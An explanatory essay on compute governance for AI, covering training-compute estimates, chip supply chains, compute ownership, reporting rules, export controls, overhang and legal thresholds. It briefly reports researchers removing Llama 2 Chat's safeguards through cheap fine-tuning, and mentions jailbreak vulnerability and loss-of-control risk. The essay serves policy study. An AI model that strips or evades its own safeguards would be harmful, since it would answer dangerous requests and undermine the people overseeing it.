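# Compute governance as a near-term measure for AI: what it can do for safety and how it could lead to a treaty

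## What compute is, who controls it and why it can be governed

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to oversee artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the hardware, chiefly specialised chips in large data centres, and the amount of calculation it does. A government may require companies to report large training projects, restrict who can buy advanced chips, or fund computing centres for universities. In more ambitious proposals, governments agree on limits and inspect one another's data centres. The approach relies on the fact that the most capable AI systems need enormous numbers of chips, which very few firms make or own. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less calculation, so a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute misses increasingly capable systems. How much compute governance can do for safety,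 and how much it can help bring about a treaty, depends heavily on how fast that happens.

### Counting calculations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the work done in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip can do that work.

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network predicts the next piece of text across a vast collection of data, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the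 Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the stages after pretraining typically need much less compute than pretraining. That was a fair description in early 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length before they answer. A rule that counts only pretraining compute therefore now misses a real part of the total.

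Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can estimate the compute of a training run:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that chips deliver in practice. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so at an assumed 40% utilisation one H100 does 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses a statement by Nvidia's chief executive to estimate an average price of about $25,000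 per chip. At that price, the chips alone cost about $800 million for the larger cluster and $80 million for the smaller one.

These estimates depend on utilisation, training time and number format. At 30% utilisation the larger run needs about 43,000 chips, and at 50% about 26,000. A developer can also use half the chips for twice as long. The figure of 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the same chip does roughly twice as many, so a cluster that trains in 8-bit reaches 10^26 operations in about half the time. The database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* makes no adjustment for precision and counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations. A legal threshold needs similar counting rules, or two honest companies will report different totals for identical runs.

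Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the compute that goes into notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. By the formula, that equals 300,000 H100s running for 90 days. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models, so the true maximum may be higher.

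Developers spend on this scale because doing so has produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly, along a power law, as compute, data and model size rise. Sastry and colleagues caution that these laws do not reliably predict performance on any particular task, which can improve suddenly. Training compute is therefore a usable but rough proxy for what a model can do.

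### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A few companies control the key steps in making AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that calculates. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic from sitting idle. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins logic to memory. Its process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough for modern AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how an international AI agreement might be enforced,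 Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield.

Some of these steps are much more specific to AI than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Counting packages or memory stacks would therefore give a regulator a much better estimate of the number of AI chips than counting wafers on TSMC's logic lines, which mostly make parts for phones, laptops and other products.

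Nvidia leads the chip designers by a wide margin. At the end of 2025 it accounted for roughly half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview*. Google is second with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It designs the architecture, and its partner Broadcom handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Huawei's chips are the main Chinese alternative. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, after official exports of Nvidia's H20 chip there paused.

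### Who owns the chips and who uses them

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough figure of 16 million in operation, assuming a one-quarter delay, or 12 million assuming two quarters. The 32,000 chips for a 10^26 run are one in 500 of the 16 million, and the 3,200 for a 10^25 run are one in 5,000. A chip register that is 99.8% complete could therefore still be missing enough chips for a 10^26 run.

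The stock of computing power is growing quickly, though growth has slowed. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the larger hyperscalers. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. China's share is somewhat larger when compute is counted by location instead of owner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)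 write in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

The companies that own the chips often do not train the leading models themselves. The figures below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), are median estimates for December 2025 and cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
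|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

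Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 40% of what was probably running. The rest served smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and older systems, such as those that choose advertisements and social media posts. A rule that applies to every AI chip would therefore cover much activity unrelated to frontier models.

When an AI developer rents chips, a regulator can question the cloud company as well as the developer. The cloud company knows how many chips the developer has rented and for how long, and can report this without the developer's help. But records of who uses which data centre quickly become outdated. For example, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI had built for its own models.

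The training run that produces a finished model uses only a minority of a developer's compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A threshold on training runs therefore covers a small share of compute use, although that share may well matter most.

### Four properties

AI development depends on compute, data, algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model) and talent (the people who do the work). Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated.

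The largest AI data centres are too big to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported that the biggest systems contained more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars in hardware, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has since kept doubling every seven months. The campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost some $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, it could match the compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra in about 39 days. A data centre with 3,200 H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, would be far less conspicuous. It would draw only about 4.5 megawatts, assuming 700 watts per chip, doubled for cooling and other overheads. Sastry and colleagues also point out that finding a data centre does not reveal what it computes, and that most data centres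 run other work alongside AI.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip does one customer's work at a time, and a cloud company can end a rental. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Trained models can be copied too, so once someone has published or stolen the weights, control over chips limits only how widely others can run them.

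Compute is also easier to measure than talent. Chips can be counted and have published specifications, whereas skill has no such unit, citation counts are a poor substitute, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct researchers. Measurements of compute are still inexact. Chip companies seldom disclose sales, and in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* the top of most 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. Rated speed is also an imperfect measure of what chips can do. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its rated computing power grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better at inference than their FLOP/s ratings imply. A rule based on FLOP/s would have captured only the smaller increase.

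Concentration strengthens the other three properties. Because one company makes EUV machines and one dominates chip packaging, an authority can count chips where they are made, which is far simpler than searching for them after sale. But only the few governments with jurisdiction over those firms have the power to do this, and any country they restrict has good reason to build its own supply chain.

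Hardware rules cannot control algorithms, another input to AI development. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as others already had. In their summary of the 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues concede that such progress lets developers reach any given capability with less compute, which makes that capability harder to detect or withhold. They reply that the effect depends on whether one cares about absolute or relative capability. If more compute keeps producing better models, the best will still come from the handful of firms with the most chips, and those firms will remain easy to find. This argument works for risks that appear first at the frontier, but it helps little with dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, which more and more developers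 will reach, or with specialised models that never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in governance into three kinds. One is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and running large AI systems. Reports from developers and cloud companies help with this, as would an international register of chips. Some monitoring can be done without much intrusion. A cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site, so an operator can often tell them apart without looking at the customer's code.

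Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what. A government can subsidise chips for universities or for safety research. A more speculative proposal is for a government to buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to adjust the pace of AI progress. Enforcement means using hardware to prevent or punish rule-breaking, for example by denying chips to those who break the rules. Other enforcement ideas require technology that has yet to be invented, such as chips that can form fast connections with only a limited number of others, or a cryptographic "start switch" for risky training runs that several parties must activate together.

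The nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, did not all endorse these mechanisms. They warn that compute governance can expose private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever runs it. The first safeguard they propose is to exclude small-scale computing. This becomes harder as algorithms improve, because a given capability then takes less compute, and a rule meant to keep covering that capability has to include smaller and smaller users.

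Governments already apply compute rules of all three kinds. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2025 California law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did a 2023 federal reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American, British and European programmes give researchers access to publicly funded computing. No binding international agreement limits compute or provides for inspecting it.

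## Deciding what a compute measure is for

Reporting rules, export controls on chips and limits on training runs all act on the same hardware, but they serve different aims, and a measure that works for one aim can be useless for another. For example, export controls give a government no information about what its own companies are training, and a reporting rule doesn't slow anyone down. Anyone who designs or judges a measure therefore has to name its aim, then trace the steps by which it would reduce harm. The steps that involve chips are often sound. Plans tend to fail at later steps, when somebody has to run a good test, use the time gained or agree to a treaty.

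### Five aims and where each can fail

The most modest aim is to learn who is training what. Developers and cloud companies report large training runs so that officials can see which firms are approaching a dangerous capability. Officials can then test the model, warn those who would have to defend against it, or write a law that fits the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) gives this as the reason Anthropic, the company he heads, backed disclosure laws in 2025. Nobody could yet say what form the risks would take, so developers would publish their safety procedures and test results, and legislators would use that evidence to write narrower rules later. This approach is weakest when officials need to act on what they learn, because an office that receives a compute figure but cannot order a test gains very little.

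A threshold can also trigger safety duties. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The threshold only picks out the few models worth an expensive examination. Any reduction in risk comes from the examination, so it depends on the quality of the tests. A single threshold can also miss dangerous models that fall below it. Sastry and colleagues point out that the federal reporting requirement of 2023 had two thresholds: 10^26 FLOP for models in general, and 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. These biological models might help someone design a weapon even with a thousandth of the compute.

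Slowing development is a more ambitious aim. With fewer chips for experiments and training, developers take longer to reach each level of capability, which gives safety researchers more time to study models at the previous level. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to do this through the supply of chips. A government could cap annual chip production, which would raise prices and discourage investment in factories that take years to build. Or it could use a reserve of compute, for example by holding back half of every order for new chips and reviewing the decision after six months. A production cap might barely affect the leading developers at first, because they use less than half of the world's AI compute and so could outbid everyone else. Epoch AI thinks their share may become much larger within a few years, and a cap would then limit them directly.

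Newer proposals leave the chips where they are and limit what companies do with them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Progress would slow by less than the cut in research compute, because researchers would keep finding better methods. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Whether the slowdown lowers the risk depends on what people do with the extra time and how fast developers not covered by the rule progress.

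A compute measure can aim to keep a capability from particular actors. Without chips, they cannot train a leading model or run many copies of one. But they may still get the capability through smuggled chips, rented chips, larger numbers of older chips, downloaded weights, or a paid account with someone else's model. Denying chips to a country can also conflict with preparing for a later agreement. If the excluded country builds its own supply chain, which Sastry and colleagues call decoupling, the chips it makes will be harder to count under that agreement.

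The remaining aim is that later agreement, whose parties would have to check on one another. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* makes the basic case that a party able to detect large clusters can detect violations of a treaty that forbids training runs above a certain size. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out national steps that could come first. Developers would assess risks before frontier training runs, then tighten their security, then submit to usage reports and data-centre audits, and finally need approval before release. The least certain part is political, because another government has to want the agreement. There is also a technical problem. Auditors based inside a company may be enough to keep it honest, but a state can tamper with hardware, interfere with supply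 chains and hide whole data centres, so experience inspecting companies at home only partly carries over to inspecting another state.

### The case for acting before a treaty

Supporters of early national measures rarely call them sufficient. Amodei says disclosure laws and chip controls "preserve optionality" but "are not enough". Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take years or decades, and progress to be "incremental and evolutionary". They argue that one government can do something useful now, and that doing so makes a treaty easier to reach and run.

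One government can limit its own companies, and later lift those limits, without another country's agreement. The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could impose limits, in some cases without Congress, whereas an international agreement needs a rival's consent to the rules and even to the choice of auditors. If China were about to take the lead, the group writes, "the US can speed up again to stay ahead."

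Early measures also provide information and practice. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to begin by disclosing how they divide their compute and having an independent auditor check the figures. They argue that if a later law requires a slowdown, a process that companies have already built and tested will make the law "faster to write and more workable". The AI Futures Project also argues, "Pacing earlier sets a precedent that makes it easier to pace later." It warns against waiting for an agreed danger point, because by the time everyone accepts that AI has passed it, AI may have passed more dangerous ones too.

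The AI Futures Project answers the usual objection to an American slowdown, which is that China would win. It argues that China might slow down too, and that the United States has some room even if China does not. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and American companies could use the time to protect their weights from theft.

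By these estimates, which come from a group that favours pacing, a national measure would gain at most a year or so, compared with years or perhaps decades for an international agreement. If China needed only four months to catch up, the government would have to lift its limits before a new office was fully staffed. The argument from practice is plausible but untested, since no government has yet turned a national compute rule into an international check. Practice is also easy to lose, as the revoked federal reporting requirement shows. Larsen and Dean think their own plan is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year it gains to build something more durable.

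### What no limit on compute will fix

Alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, does not depend on the size of the training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Two companies can each use 10^26 FLOP and produce very different models. A compute rule can require a developer to check its model, or give it time to do so, but cannot make the model safe.

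A compute rule also cannot recall weights that a developer has published. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released after considerable safety work. Researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and the altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. A register of large clusters would not have detected this work because it needed only one chip.

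Small specialised models fall below compute thresholds for a similar reason. A biological model might help identify a new pathogen after only a few runs on modest hardware, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover much harmless research. Thresholds also miss changes that developers make to general models trained below them. *Beyond the Threshold* gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under most proposed thresholds, which fine-tuning on chosen data could make dangerous with little extra compute.

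### Power, secrets and false comfort

Some compute measures would give someone the power to stop a company from training a model. Sastry and colleagues warn that society rarely entrusts policymakers with control over the pace of a whole technical field, and that powerful firms may capture the regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is similarly suspicious of the industry. Amodei had called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was, in Karpf's view, winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's later proposals for legislation met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

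Simple numerical rules offer some protection against biased or corrupt enforcement. The AI Futures Project observes that a compute limit applies to all frontier companies alike, so an official cannot easily use it to punish one of them. If a company bribes an official to overlook forbidden computing, investigators can check the company's computing records against the rule. They would find it much harder to prove that an assessor's judgement of risk was biased. But equal percentages preserve existing leads. On the estimates for December 2025, a rule that left every developer 5% of its compute for improving capabilities would have given OpenAI about 87,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI about 31,000.

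Surveillance and the loss of trade secrets are practical worries as well as matters of principle. The compute used to train a model shows rivals what it would cost to match it, which is one reason developers stopped publishing the figure. Cloud companies keep the location and capacity of their data centres quiet for security. An office that collected all this information would be an attractive target for spies. Sastry and colleagues answer that a narrow rule needs little beyond the rental records that cloud companies already hold. In early 2024, renting enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run cost at least $100 million, so a check on such customers would affect no private individual. Small customers would lose this protection if the threshold were set much lower. Future hardware might send the regulator only a single bit that means "compliant" or "not compliant". Nuclear inspectors have similar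 "information barriers", which confirm facts about a warhead without exposing its design.

Karpf warns of false reassurance in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Larsen and Dean would say that audited disclosures at least let competitors and the public trust a company that claims to be slowing down. That is true, but an accurate audit can also confirm that a company is spending most of its compute on making its models stronger. Karpf's objection holds for any measure that only requires disclosure, and only a penalty or a power to intervene would fully answer it.

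### The overhang argument

A cap on training compute may create an overhang, or stored potential for rapid progress. While the cap lasts, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When it ends, developers can use all of these at once, and capabilities may jump past the levels that safety researchers most needed time to study. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely.

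The hardware part is easy to estimate. If a cap on training did not limit chip production for three years, and the computing power added each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the quarterly addition would be about 16 times as large at the end (2.5^3). A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates that a fixed budget would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming three new generations of chips with a fourfold gain in each. The fourfold figure comes from a single comparison of two gaming cards, so 64 is probably too high for data-centre chips, but a fixed budget would still buy more. A limit on chip production would let far less computing power accumulate.

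More chips do not by themselves cause a jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds two conditions: the cap must end suddenly or companies must evade it, and developers must be able to make up the lost ground. Suppose that a cap holds for *t* years and that developers then quickly recover a fraction *c* of the progress they missed:

lasting delay = (1 − *c*) × *t*

sudden jump = *c* × *t* years of normal progress

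With a two-year cap and *c* = 0.5, society gains one year, then gets a year's progress almost at once when the cap ends. Nobody knows *c*. AI Impacts places it between the extremes and gives reasons to think that full catch-up is unrealistic. A 10^28 FLOP run goes better for a developer that has already done a 10^27 run, and progress brings in revenue, recruits and AI tools that speed up the next step. The revenue effect is weaker if a rule shifts compute to serving paying customers, because developers keep earning.

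It is harder to assess how a compute cap would affect the development of better methods. One comment on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that scarce compute would push researchers towards efficiency gains that they now neglect, and that some of those gains would work at larger scale once the cap ended. Sastry and colleagues think the extra incentive is small because companies already have very strong reasons to save compute. A search for examples of overhang in other technologies found none, but AI Impacts doubts that any past technology is a close enough parallel to settle the question.

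*Against "argument from overhang risk"* usefully distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm from the claim that it helps less than it seems. Any *c* above zero makes a pause less helpful than its length suggests. To show net harm, a critic must also show that the jump does more harm than the delay does good.

Much of this depends on how the measure is designed. AI Impacts prefers a ceiling that rises gradually to one that ends all at once. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) proposes slowing progress most in the range of capabilities where safety work is most effective. Both suggestions are in tension with the case for national action, which counts easy reversal as an advantage. If a government drops its cap overnight because China is catching up, it causes the sudden release feared in the overhang argument. A law can reduce this problem by setting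 in advance the steps by which the ceiling would rise.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They argue that governments would need increasingly harsh measures to restrict access, because knowledge of how to train models is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Restriction also leaves the world dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one exposes every product that relies on it, much as worms once spread through computers that nearly all ran Microsoft Windows. It also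 provides no further defence if the weights leak.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues for putting the effort into resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover, through security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and early-warning systems. Its main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. The paper calls chip export controls a "modest" intervention but estimates that dangerous capabilities become widely available within a few months anyway. It argues that a government trying to limit their spread further would have to restrict published weights, then paid access, then perhaps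 research, and it asks supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

The critique is strongest against measures that deny access and barely applies to measures that provide information. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend transparency requirements for developers and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents. They also accept that testing before release can give defenders a head start, so a delay of a few months has some value if somebody uses it to build defences. They admit that the American government has been poor at building resilience.

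The main disagreement is over irreversible harms. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero. The AI Futures Project starts from the worry that one irreversible failure would leave nobody to learn from it. *AI is not normal technology* adds that gradual effects so far do not show that later effects will be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their advice, such as encouraging openly published models, would make a superintelligent system harder to control if one appeared. Someone who takes that possibility seriously will want some restriction as well as resilience.

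### Too little, or too soon

Some people think that only a halt would be adequate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proceeds from the belief that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. On that premise, a year's delay is worth little in itself, and a reporting law could do harm if legislators treated it as a solution and moved on. But a halt would need much of the same infrastructure as these more limited measures. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that it would be hard to verify a ban, and especially to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Larsen and Dean name that institute's proposed agreement as one possible use of the year they hope to gain. A supporter of a halt can therefore judge each measure by whether it leaves behind something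 a halt would require. A chip register and trained inspectors would meet that test, but a duty to publish a safety policy would not.

Others think any compute rule is premature. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Amodei accepted part of this objection for 2023 and 2024, when he thought early laws risked imposing pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, but he now says the risks have arrived. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes an if-then rule as a middle course. Government would decide now which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky, but would press companies to move compute and staff elsewhere only after they crossed a stated line. This answers much of the objection, because government would not restrict companies until it had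 evidence. But someone has to start measuring before companies get near the line, so even a cautious government has reason to require some reporting early.

### Matching measures to aims

The ratings below take each measure alone and assume that officials enforce it and keep its limits current.

| Aim | Compute reports | Safety duties above a threshold | Chip export controls | Chip tracking and data-centre detection | Cap on compute for capabilities research |
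|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn who is training what | Helps | Helps | Helps little: licences show only foreign buyers | Helps: finds clusters, not their purpose | Helps little without reports |
| Trigger safety duties | Helps: shows who is over the line | Helps, if the tests are good | Does nothing | Helps little: exposes undeclared clusters | Does nothing |
| Slow development to gain time | Does nothing | Helps little: testing delays release | Helps little: slows only those it excludes | Does nothing | Helps, while rivals stay behind |
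| Keep capability from some actors | Helps little: flags suspicious cloud customers | Helps little: better security makes theft harder | Helps for a limited time | Helps: exposes smuggling | Helps little: leaves rivals less to copy |
| Prepare for a treaty | Helps | Helps little: gives practice in testing | Helps little: may spur separate supply chains | Helps | Helps: gives practice in auditing |

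## Setting a training-compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend these thresholds as a first filter that identifies models for closer examination but does not show that they are dangerous. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but they require a model that already exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore require developers whose models exceed the threshold to notify a regulator and test those models, and would base the choice of safeguards on the test results. Some precautions could apply automatically above the threshold, provided that officials can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

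Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticised thresholds in the same year. According to Heim and Koessler, she argued that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that a fixed threshold may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks what a threshold is for and misdescribes the laws that use one, which mainly require developers to notify, test and report.

This is a good answer for a harmless model above the threshold, since its developer pays for some tests and then releases it, but a poor one for a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody has to examine. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and risk, but they thought the change might be gradual. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 favour Hooker on this point.

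### The number

No formula gives the right threshold, and Heim and Koessler stress how little anyone knows about the risk associated with a given amount of compute.

One approach is to find the smallest training run that has produced the capability of concern, then set the threshold lower to allow for developers who could get there with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and none of these improvements. A developer who applies them might match it with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss the second model.

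The designer can also start from how many models an office can examine in a year, which will usually give a higher threshold. If the two thresholds are far apart, the rule can require a short notification above the lower one and a full examination above the higher one.

### What counts

The rule must also list the activities that count towards the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often after another company has taken it over, so counting fine-tuning would require a new measurement for each version.

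Post-training compute is no longer small enough to leave out of the threshold, because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning. If a rule counted only pretraining, a developer could stay below the threshold by shifting compute to reinforcement learning. The concern about repeated measurement is still reasonable for small adjustments that other companies make to a model.

Both the EU and California laws count more than pretraining compute. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage that Heim and Koessler quote, includes all the compute a developer uses to enhance a model before deployment, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is material that one model writes for training another. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning,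 reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). California's list does not mention synthetic data.

The choice can decide whether a rule applies. The table takes a hypothetical model and adds up its compute in three ways.

| Activity | FLOP used | Pretraining only | California's list | EU recital |
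|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | – | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | – | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Total counted | | 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

With a threshold of 10^26, only the European method would catch this model.

Distillation is the hardest case. If a rule doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, a developer can train one very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a capable small one whose own total is far below the threshold. If the rule does count that compute, every small model distilled from a large one has an enormous total, including many that hobbyists made. New York's legislature tried a third approach in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in 2025. The original text covered models distilled from a frontier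 model only if they cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

### Tests of the company and of the model

A compute threshold alone would apply equally to a university and a trillion-dollar company, so California's SB 53 adds a revenue test. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. A California Assembly analysis of the bill says that a developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report.

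Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts. But a laboratory funded by investors can train a leading model before it has sold anything, and a fast-growing company escapes the heavier duties until the following January. A spending test would cover both. According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 doesn't use compute and instead covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending is harder to audit than revenue, because a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chip rentals count towards which model. Fixed dollar thresholds also go out of date, because $5 million buys a more capable model as compute gets cheaper.

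Testing a model's capabilities would address the danger most directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time fell below California's threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested them and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

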